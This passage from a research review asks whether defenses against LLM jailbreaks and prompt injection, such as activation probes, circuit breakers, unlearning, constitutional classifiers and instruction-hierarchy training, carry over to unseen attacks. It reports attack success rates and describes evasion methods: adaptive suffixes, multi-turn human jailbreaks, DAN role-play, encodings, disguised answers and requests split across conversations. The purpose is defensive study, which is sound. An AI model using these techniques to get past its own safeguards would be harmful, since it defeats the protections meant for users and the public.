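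*Beyond AUROC* has several limitations. All four models are small and fairly old. The team adapted HiddenDetect to the test and wrote its own version of GradSafe for three models, so these versions may account for some of the low scores. Three of the twelve families have fewer than 50 prompts. The detection rates count every attack prompt, whether or not it would have worked. When the team checked 40 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on.

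The attacks were also published ones that were not designed to evade the detectors, and attackers who adapt can do much better. Zhang and colleagues optimized suffixes to evade HiddenDetect. The suffixes both jailbroke the model and escaped detection in 78% of cases on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. They report that MTK still caught 85% of attacks adapted to it on Vicuna.

### Where in the prompt the signal is

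A detector can miss harm that the model does represent if it reads the wrong token. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, using the activations at the last token. The test used new harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreak templates, along with harmless XSTest prompts that look harmful:

| Model | Plain requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | XSTest flagged | Jailbreaks caught, all tokens | XSTest flagged, all tokens |
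|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

For 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request within the prompt. In all of them, the same probe detected harm at the request's tokens, but the signal had faded by the end of the prompt. Taking the probe's highest score across all tokens didn't help, because it flagged every XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak.

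The last two columns show a detector that uses the whole sequence of activations z. Doda fitted one statistical model to sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones, then scored each new prompt by

s = (1/T) [ log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | harmless) ]

where T is the number of tokens. This detector had no jailbreaks in its training data, so its results are some of the best evidence that reading activations can cover unseen attacks. But XSTest prompts are much shorter than jailbreak templates, and Doda leaves tests that control for length to future work. Kirch and colleagues' probes, which often failed on held-out attacks, also read only the last token.

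Narrow training data can cause similar failures. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same sets, but on Llama 3.1 70B they recognized at most 17% of the requests in AdvBench, which aren't disguised. Doda's probes recognized over 99% of these requests on much smaller models, so probably the activations contain the necessary information and narrow training leads the probes to use something else.

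Wang, Wei and colleagues tested what a probe on Llama 3.1 8B detects by replacing the harmful part of each request with something harmless and keeping the grammar, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probe still flagged 79% of the edited AdvBench requests, but only 4% after GPT-4o rephrased them so that they no longer read like the originals. Refusal training and text classifiers can learn the same kind of shortcut, relying on how a request is phrased. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that an activation-based score only tied with a word-based classifier on held-out datasets, although they mostly used a 1-billion-parameter model and tested compliance with written rules as well as safety.

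### Probes on larger and deployed models

Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. On held-out datasets, Fomin's probes had an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.920 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.910 in a partial test on Llama 3.3 70B.

Still, the 8B probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, about twice as many as Llama Guard, a text guard with a similar false positive rate. The probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard did better on plain harmful requests, catching nearly all of them while the probe caught 64.7%. These tests held out whole datasets, but the probe may have trained on similar attacks from other datasets.

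Asking the model to classify the prompt can make its activations more informative. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short classification instruction after the user's message and read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points. Telling the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining either, raised AUROC about as much as using "malicious" and "benign", though the meaningful labels helped more at a 1% false positive rate.

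Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied a much larger system in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on two kinds of attack that were absent from training. The first applied known jailbreak methods, such as adding a GCG suffix, to harmful requests. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as part of a story.

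| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Stories missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 75.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 19.7% |

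The two linear probes differ mainly in how they combine scores from different tokens. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request, while taking the highest running average catches it but flags three quarters of the harmless conversations. Doda found a similar trade-off. The selected probe weights the token scores and averages them over windows of ten tokens, which kept most of the gain against jailbreaks with far fewer false positives.

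The selected probe detected unseen jailbreak methods better than the prompted language model did, but it missed twice as many requests rewritten as stories. Suffix attacks leave the original request intact, so a probe can still detect it at some tokens. The probe generalized much less well to stories, which reword the request.

Anthropic's results are stronger, but they don't cleanly test whether detection carries over to unseen families. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) trained a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This nearly matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, with a tiny fraction of the compute. The attempts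 came from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, but these red-teamers may have used familiar methods. The probe reads the model's answer as well as the prompt, so some of its success may come from recognizing harmful output.

The probe and a text classifier overlapped less in their errors than two text classifiers did, and combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. In a trial on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a system that combined them flagged 0.05% of requests. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious vulnerability, which let them get answers to most, but not all, of the target questions.

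A defender can also use activations to detect that an attack family is new. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares a stream of attack prompts with each known attack method. Its monitor raises an alarm if even the best-fitting method fits the last ten prompts poorly for three steps in a row. It detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and a version that used the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either monitor to MTK or Prompt Guard 2 raised the share of successful jailbreaks sent for stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the ten-prompt monitor's decision still depends partly on the old source until 12 prompts have arrived from the new one, so an attacker who needs only a few attempts could finish before it reacts.

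## Do defenses that judge the response carry over further?

Defenses that act on harmful answers carry over to a wider range of attacks than most defenses that act on prompts, as long as the answer is openly harmful. They do much worse when the attacker also changes what the answer looks like.

### Different attacks, same answer

A role-play script and a Base64 string can both get a model to write the same instructions for making a bomb. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* that jailbreak prompts vary widely, while the responses mostly draw on the same harmful knowledge. This suggests a third possibility, that defenses generalize by shared outcome. A defense based on the outcome wouldn't have to identify the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested output detectors against past-tense requests for much the same reason, and the active monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime*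 also relies on a harmful response.

If the shared-outcome explanation is right, a defense trained on harmful answers should stop an unfamiliar attack that produces a familiar kind of answer, and miss a familiar attack whose answer comes in an unfamiliar form. The defender also has to cover harms instead of attacks. The list of harms is probably easier to complete, because the developer decides which harms to block, while attackers decide which attacks to try.

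### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, disrupt a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(a, a′))

where a is the original model's activations and a′ is those of the model in training. The loss reaches zero once a′ is at right angles to a, which usually leaves the model unable to continue coherently. On harmless text, the loss is the distance between a and a′, so the model keeps its ordinary behavior. The harmful-text loss has all the weight at the start of training, and the two have equal weight by the end.

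Llama 3 would normally refuse the harmful requests, so for models like this Zou and colleagues removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. The training includes no jailbreaks. These are the attack success rates:

| Test | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
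| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Answer opening written by the attacker | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

On Mistral, carry-over was 0.95 for attacker-written openings, 0.87 for GCG, 0.79 for translation and 0.66 for PAIR. These attacks exploit quite different weaknesses, so neither wording nor mechanism explains the results well. R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack it was trained against, slightly better, but it gave little protection against PAIR.

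The defense had modest side effects. Mistral refused 3.4% of harmless WildChat requests, up from 2.0%, and Llama 3 refused 6.2%, up from 2.2%. Scores on general ability hardly changed, and the defense needs no extra computation once the model is in use.

Zou and colleagues also used the same training data for a simpler defense, a probe. This small neural network monitored the model's activations during the answer and stopped the model if it classified any token as harmful. At about the same over-refusal rate, attacks on Mistral over five tests succeeded 14.3% of the time with the probe, 11.2% with circuit breakers and 80.6% with no defense. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from acting on the answer, whichever way the defense does it. But the attackers in these tests didn't know about the probe or try to evade it.

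Similarity still matters for these defenses, but now it is the similarity between harms. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model's protection in the other categories depended largely on how close those categories were to its training data. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime.

### Harder attacks on circuit breakers

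In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to attacks on the model's input embeddings and raised their success rate from the 9.6% and 15.7% that Zou and colleagues had reported to 100%. These attacks require access to the model's weights, and Schwinn cautions that the result might not transfer to ordinary prompts.

Ordinary prompts turned out to be enough. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers attack defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. Each person had up to 30 minutes per harmful request, and up to three people could try the same one. The automated column below counts a request as jailbroken if any of six attacks worked:

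| Defense | Automated attacks | Human attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, which also teaches refusal partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |

People also jailbroke Cygnet, a more heavily modified model that includes circuit breakers, on 70.4% of requests. Zou and colleagues had reported 0% for every text-based attack they tried on it. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, but the human attackers also had more freedom than the automated ones, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference. Circuit breakers held up better than latent adversarial training against people, although the two had similar results against automated attacks.

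Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, did about as well. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), it succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original Llama 3.

They then tested how the model represents a harmful answer by taking the final answers from five successful conversations and feeding each one back to the model after different text. They ran the activations through a classifier that could separate ordinary harmful and harmless answers with over 99% accuracy. It generally labeled an answer's activations harmful when the answer followed a direct request, but mostly harmless when the same words followed the full conversation. Putting the whole conversation into a single message made almost no difference, so the context seems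 to matter more than the number of turns.

This is a serious problem for the theory behind circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues argue that the representation a model uses to generate harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that elicits it, but in these conversations it did. The activations during an answer also reflect everything before it, so a defense that acts on them still depends partly on the prompt. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined only five conversations, and they chose ones that had already bypassed the circuit breakers.

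*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) also found that a defense's measured effect depends on which attacks are used to test it. It tested an intervention that it also calls rerouting, and picked one of nine attacks for each harmful request. On Gemma 3, when attacks were chosen for having the highest risk scores before the intervention, their scores fell from 0.97 to 0.57. When attacks were chosen for the risk they retained after it, their scores fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. Testing a defense on the attacks that work best without it can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

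### Unlearning harmful answers

Unlearning trains a model to make harmful answers very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues began with 100 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer h and a refusal. One part of their loss is

−log σ( −β log [ p(h | x) / p₀(h | x) ] )

where x is the question, p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as h becomes less likely than it was originally. Two other parts make refusals more likely and preserve normal answers in 1,000 harmless conversations. They call this Safe Unlearning, and it uses no jailbreak prompts.

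They tested it on 100 harmful questions that weren't in the training data. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with over-refusal on XSTest in the last row:

| Test | Undefended | Plain refusals | Circuit breakers | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 67.8% | 54.3% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 91% | 78% | 4% | 1% |
| GCG | 73% | 68% | 3% | 4% |
| PAIR | 80% | 69% | 7% | 15% |
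| Answer opening written by the attacker | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-refusal | 4.0% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 29.6% |

The model in the plain-refusal column was trained on the same questions and refusals but never on the harmful answers, and it gained little protection. That comparison makes these results some of the best evidence for the shared-outcome explanation. Training against harmful answers may also explain why refusal training worked better for Sheshadri and colleagues than for Yu and colleagues.

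Safe Unlearning's over-refusal is a drawback on Llama, though the rate was only 7.2% on Mistral. Circuit breakers gave similar protection with much less over-refusal. The undefended model may be unusually vulnerable because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the harmless conversations, and such fine-tuning can erode safety training.

Unlearning how to steal may help with questions about bombs because harmful answers on different topics resemble each other. Zhang and colleagues found that the activations for different harmful answers clustered together. The answers also shared steps, such as getting a false ID, and stock openings. After training, these openings became very unlikely in answers to harmful questions but not in an answer to a question about business etiquette. The model still gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions on closely related topics.

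"Unlearning" may be a misleading name, because the knowledge can survive. Li and colleagues tested a model trained with another method, RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text. On 43 questions about dual-use biology, the share of answers that people recovered was 25.6 percentage points higher than the share recovered by six automated attacks combined.

Safe Unlearning also works less well when there is no typical harmful answer to unlearn. Many of PAIR's successful attacks made open-ended requests, such as for a persuasive article based on false claims, which a model can write in many different ways. In another test, with GCG, Safe Unlearning did poorly on subtle discrimination and on content whose harm depends on the user's purpose. In these cases, attacks on different questions may produce responses with little in common.

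### Classifiers that read the answer

A separate classifier can judge the answer without changing the protected model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each category. Automated tools then translate and paraphrase these examples or add known jailbreak techniques.

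Anthropic trained one classifier to read the prompt and another to read only the answer. After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but in about 1.2% of attacks the system stopped the answer too late to prevent a harmful leak.

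The test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts that relied on techniques absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier prototype, no one found a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions, but that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

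On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with the answer classifier added as well. The prompt classifier seems to account for most of the reduction, but it was also added first. Sharma and colleagues don't report results for the answer classifier alone on this sample, so it's unclear how much reading the answer would help by itself.

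Their comparison on unseen attacks is more favorable to classifiers that judge the answer. Prompt classifiers did worse on held-out attacks than on familiar ones, although the gap narrowed with larger models. Answer classifiers did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that a new attack produces a new kind of prompt but not necessarily a new kind of answer, which is what the shared-outcome explanation predicts. They also suspect that the held-out jailbreaks degraded the model's answers more often, which made those answers easier to flag. If so, part of the answer classifiers' advantage came from this particular set of attacks.

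An answer guard isn't always the better choice. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested the classifier WildGuard as both a prompt guard and an answer guard. Averaged over five attacks on two older models, it cut attack success by 79.9% when it screened prompts and by 70.8% when it screened prompts together with their responses. Screening prompts lowered a measure of answer quality by 9.6%, compared with 6.8% for screening responses. WildGuard may have trained on similar prompts, which would favor it as a prompt guard.

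Guarding both the prompt and the response reduced attack success more than guarding either alone. Two prompt guards followed by two response guards cut attack success by 92.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, while a pair of prompt guards cut it by 90.4% and 84.8%. The four guards flagged 7% to 8% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.2% for the pair. In a test on Llama 3 8B, the four guards added about half a second to the response time.

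### When the answer changes form

An attacker who can disguise a request can often ask for a disguised answer too. Simple encodings such as Base64 may not help the attacker much, because a capable classifier can read them without the prompt. Disguises that depend on the prompt are harder to detect. For example, if the prompt tells the model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, the answer may look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that this worked against the earlier Constitutional Classifiers, and that attackers also succeeded by scattering pieces of a request through a long, harmless text, often while asking for a disguised answer.

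Red-teamers reported a similar weakness in circuit breakers. They told Li and colleagues that the defense seemed to react to particular words in the answer, so using other names for the same things often got past it. One complained that the defense garbled answers to innocent medical questions once they mentioned disease. In these cases the defense seems to have learned the surface form of harmful answers, just as a prompt guard can learn that of attacks.

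Disguises can make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of this general kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They tested several versions with paid red-teamers, counting a vulnerability as serious if an attack got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight target questions:

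| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

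The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. Together, they had 8 serious vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate. This is decent evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, although the protected models, target questions and payments to red-teamers changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and much effort.

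When a defense reads the prompt as well as the response, the question of how it generalizes returns. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that exchange classifiers, which read both, catch scattered requests because the model often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles ciphers from the classifier's training. Sharma and colleagues trained their prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable by itself. Both defenses depend on training that covers some of the ways attackers disguise answers, and this training could extend to new disguises through similar wording or through a shared mechanism. To test this directly, researchers could train an exchange classifier on one disguise, such as substituted terms, and try it on another, such as metaphor.

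Even an exchange classifier can miss an attack in which each exchange is harmless by itself. An attacker can split a dangerous project into innocent questions, ask them in separate conversations and combine the answers elsewhere. No single response contains the harmful outcome, so a defense would have to connect the conversations to detect the attack.

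## Do role-play, encoding and instruction conflict predict what carries over?

Labels such as "role-play" and "encoding" predict whether a defense against one attack will work on others with the same label only when the label identifies a narrow weakness. Defenses trained on one kind of prompt injection (instructions hidden in documents) often stop other kinds. "Role-play" and "encoding" are much broader labels, because each groups attacks that may need different defenses.

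### The parts of a role-play jailbreak

A role-play jailbreak usually gives the model a persona to play, a fictional story in which the request comes up, and an order not to refuse.

A jailbreak's instructions can work without a role-play character. Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by using only refusal suppression, which sets rules against refusing. When they inverted these rules, for example by suggesting that the model consider apologizing, GPT-4 answered none of the harmful requests. They also note that DAN, a role-play jailbreak, combines detailed character instructions with a demand that answers open with the character's name. A defense trained on DAN could learn to resist the character, the dictated opening or both, and testing it on more versions of DAN wouldn't reveal which.

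*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* separates the parts of such prompts more carefully. The researchers wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into a persona, a scenario, and a block of task, rules and output instructions. They compared all eight combinations of these parts, using the same harmful requests and matched harmless ones. The effect of each part depended on the others, and a part that did little alone could matter a lot when the others were present.

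The successful attacks did have something in common inside the model. Let r be the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests without any role-play, and δ the same difference inside the role-play prompt. The researchers measured

score = (δ · r) / |r|²

A score near 1 means the role-play left the difference at about full strength, and a score near 0 means little of it remained. When role-play overcame a refusal, the score stayed high at the tokens of the request but fell at the tokens just before the answer. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had weakened by the time they began to answer. Reversing some of these changes restored refusal.

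The study doesn't test which part of a jailbreak a defense learns to resist, because it edits undefended models instead of training defenses. Its eight combinations would make a good test, though. A researcher could train a defense on the persona alone and try it on the other parts, then repeat this with each of the other parts.

Related evidence suggests that protection varies across attacks. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) defended Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that processes text with a running memory instead of attention. Their defense uses a linear detector to flag harmful prompts, then pushes the model's activations toward refusal. It cut the success rate of prefix injection from 98.0% to 5.0%, but fictional framing still succeeded 16.5% of the time and persona role-play 30.0%. The persona's direction in activation space differed from the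 refusal direction, which may be why strengthening refusal helped less against role-play. However, the three attacks may not have been equally strong without the defense. Giving a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired worked just as well, so the steering added no protection of its own.

Their detector can't succeed in training just by flagging role-play, because Bosco and Srinivasan put both harmful and harmless requests inside the jailbreak templates.

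A defense can also target the persona directly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that tracks how close a model is to its default assistant character, and a method that limits how far activations can drift from that character. In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen 3 32B to act as a broker of insider-trading information. With the limit in place, the model still took the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. One conversation is very weak evidence, and a prompt that orders the model not to refuse, without assigning it a character, might not move activations along this direction.

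### Decoding a request and recognizing the harm

An encoding attack has to get through two steps. The model must work out what the text means, and then it must fail to refuse. As a simplified model,

success rate = d × c

where d is the share of requests that the model decodes and c is the share of decoded requests that it answers.

Suppose a model decodes 80% of requests in code A but only 20% in code B, and answers 90% of the harmful requests it decodes. Attacks in A then succeed 72% of the time and attacks in B 18%. If training on A teaches the model to recognize harm after decoding, the share of decoded harmful requests it answers might fall to 9% for both codes, and carry-over to B would be 0.9. If training teaches it only to refuse text that looks like A, attacks in B will still succeed 18% of the time. Poor decoding keeps that rate low and can hide the failure to generalize, but the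 rate will rise to 72% when a later model can decode B as well as A.

A language model may recognize harmful content only after writing some of it in plain text. The simplified model leaves this out because it treats decoding as all or nothing. Wei and colleagues found that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the answer, but that doing both was by far the most effective. They take this as a sign that the decoded start of an answer helps the language model decide whether to refuse. If so, a defense that works against encoded requests could still fail when the attacker also asks for an encoded answer.

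The attacks under this label also differ in how much decoding they need. ROT13 and Morse code change every character. Pig Latin rearranges letters within words, and some attacks split sensitive words into pieces or swap them for synonyms. Reading a synonym takes no special skill, so training a model to decode ciphers may not help it against synonym swaps. Wei and colleagues' category of mismatched generalization is broader still. It includes long lists of unrelated requests and demands for unusual output formats, which may not disguise the harmful request.

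Neither the Morse code test in *RapidResponseBench* nor OpenAI's ROT13 example settles whether protection against one encoding carries over to another. Ball and colleagues left encodings out of their steering experiments.

Vulnerability to encodings also varies a lot between models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested jailbreak prompts on eight models and found that role-play, injected instructions and GCG suffixes were the most effective overall. But Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking was unexpectedly vulnerable to Base64, so a developer can't assume that an encoding is harmless just because it fails on another recent model.

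### Ranking instructions by their source

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model which text to obey when instructions conflict. The system message has the highest rank, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and the output of tools such as web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. Start with the set of all possible responses and go down the ranks. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still allowed and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the next source's instructions, then

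Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the system message requires lowercase and the user asks for a poem, the model should write the poem in lowercase. If the user asks for capitals, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's.

Ranking instructions by priority suits prompt injection, because an instruction in a web page ranks below the user's request. It suits jailbreaks less well, because a user who asks for something dangerous may not be contradicting any earlier instruction. The ranking then helps only if higher-ranked text forbids the answer.

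Wallace, Xiao and colleagues developed the method at OpenAI with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The training attacks included prompt injections and attempts to extract the system message.

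They deliberately left out jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than web browsing. Robustness improved against all three, by over 30% for jailbreaks. There are three reasons to doubt that a shared mechanism produced this carry-over, although the result looks like strong evidence for it.

The first is that they put the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank. A model that had learned only to obey the ranking should have followed them, so the trained model must also have learned something else, perhaps to distrust manipulative text.

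The training data also included some jailbreak-like prompts. In one example, a user tells the model that it is now DAN, and the correct response is a refusal. Some of the protection could therefore come from similarity to role-play prompts seen in training.

The third is over-refusal. The trained model became more likely to refuse harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, which suggests it had partly learned to recognize the templates. Wallace and colleagues expected little effect on ordinary use because they built this test to target the model's likely weak spots.

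Stronger attacks soon showed the limits of these early methods. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) gives each type of message its own learned marker to help the model tell the types apart. Its models, including those trained on hierarchy data, almost never responded safely in a test of adaptive jailbreaks on 50 malicious requests.

### Later tests with no safety data

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They trained reasoning models on 7,192 tasks, none of which concerns safety. The tasks have rules that a program can check, such as a required format or keyword, and in half of them the user's message conflicts with the system message.

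At test time, they put safety rules in the system message. The table compares each model before and after training, with the same rules and the same hint to reason about conflicts. The jailbreaks come from WildJailbreak, and the injections from TensorTrust, a game in which attackers try to override a defender's instructions. The carry-over figures are calculated from the published success rates:

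| Model | Jailbreaks, before → after | Carry-over | Injections, before → after | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 73.3% → 54.7% | 0.25 | 54.8% → 46.8% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.1% → 41.3% | 0.36 | 49.1% → 32.6% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 49.6% → 31.8% | 0.36 | 50.3% → 36.6% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 38.2% → 24.0% | 0.37 | 11.8% → 6.8% | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.1% → 71.1% | 0.19 | 39.5% → 57.9% | −0.47 |

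Conflicting instructions about capital letters look nothing like a role-play jailbreak, so this result is good evidence that a shared mechanism can produce some carry-over without similar wording. The effect is moderate, though, and many attacks still worked. Over-refusal explains little of the effect, since every model answered at least 96% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

The conflicts themselves seem to matter. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the same number of tasks without conflicts, jailbreaks succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 41.3% after the full training. General practice at following instructions therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement.

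Phi-4-mini is the exception. Injections worked better on it after training, but its score for helpful responses on TensorTrust also rose from 33.3% to 71.7%. Before training, it may have resisted injections mainly because it often failed to follow instructions of any kind.

Guo and colleagues applied a similar idea to GPT-5-Mini. They trained the model to follow simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another language model kept revising its attacks. They excluded jailbreaks because a program can't grade them objectively. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, a carry-over of 0.89. But the test used difficult conversations typical of real use, which aren't necessarily jailbreaks, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than it appears.

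Carry-over to prompt injection depended heavily on the benchmark. The model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on OpenAI's internal test, but only from 0.88 to 0.91 on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. If these scores are the share of attacks resisted, carry-over is 1 on the first and 0.25 on the second.

Guo and colleagues also show that over-refusal can easily be mistaken for safety. Some of their training tasks penalize refusing harmless requests that look forbidden. Without those tasks, the safety score rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.974, while helpfulness dropped from 0.773 to 0.613.

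### Between prompt injection and jailbreaks

Defenses against prompt injection carry over well to other injections. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to ignore simple instructions planted in a part of the prompt marked as untrusted data. The training used ordinary questions, with no tools or web browsing. The attack success rate still fell from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, which hides attacks in tool outputs, and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo, another test with tools.

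The training can still teach a shortcut. When Chen and colleagues always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. It completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning raised that to 84.5%.

*BASIS* (2026) reports similar carry-over for detection. Using Qwen3 8B, the researchers trained one probe on each of six types of injection and tested each probe on all six. The types include a plain added instruction, an order to ignore earlier text and a fake completed answer. Every probe ranked every attack above the clean prompts, including attacks of types it wasn't trained on. None of the attacks were adapted to the probes.

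Chen and colleagues' defense relies on where an instruction appears. The model should ignore any instruction in the data slot, however persuasive or oddly worded. This doesn't help against a jailbreak, which usually arrives in the user's message, where the model is supposed to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues treat jailbreaks as out of scope for this reason.

Carry-over in the other direction should be weak for a similar reason. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it no obvious reason to resist an injection that asks for something harmless, such as answering in emoji. This is consistent with Biswas's tests, in which guards caught most jailbreaks but missed most instructions hidden in documents.

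Fomin provides a test in both directions for activation-based probes. Besides holding out one dataset at a time, Fomin held out whole categories:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in documents and tool outputs | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |

Removing all the jailbreak datasets or all the injection datasets from training hardly mattered. Other data probably made up for the loss, since the benchmark also has mixed datasets, some of which contain jailbreaks, and these don't appear among the categories that Fomin held out. It is also possible, though less likely, that training on each category protects against the other.

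### How narrow does a label have to be?

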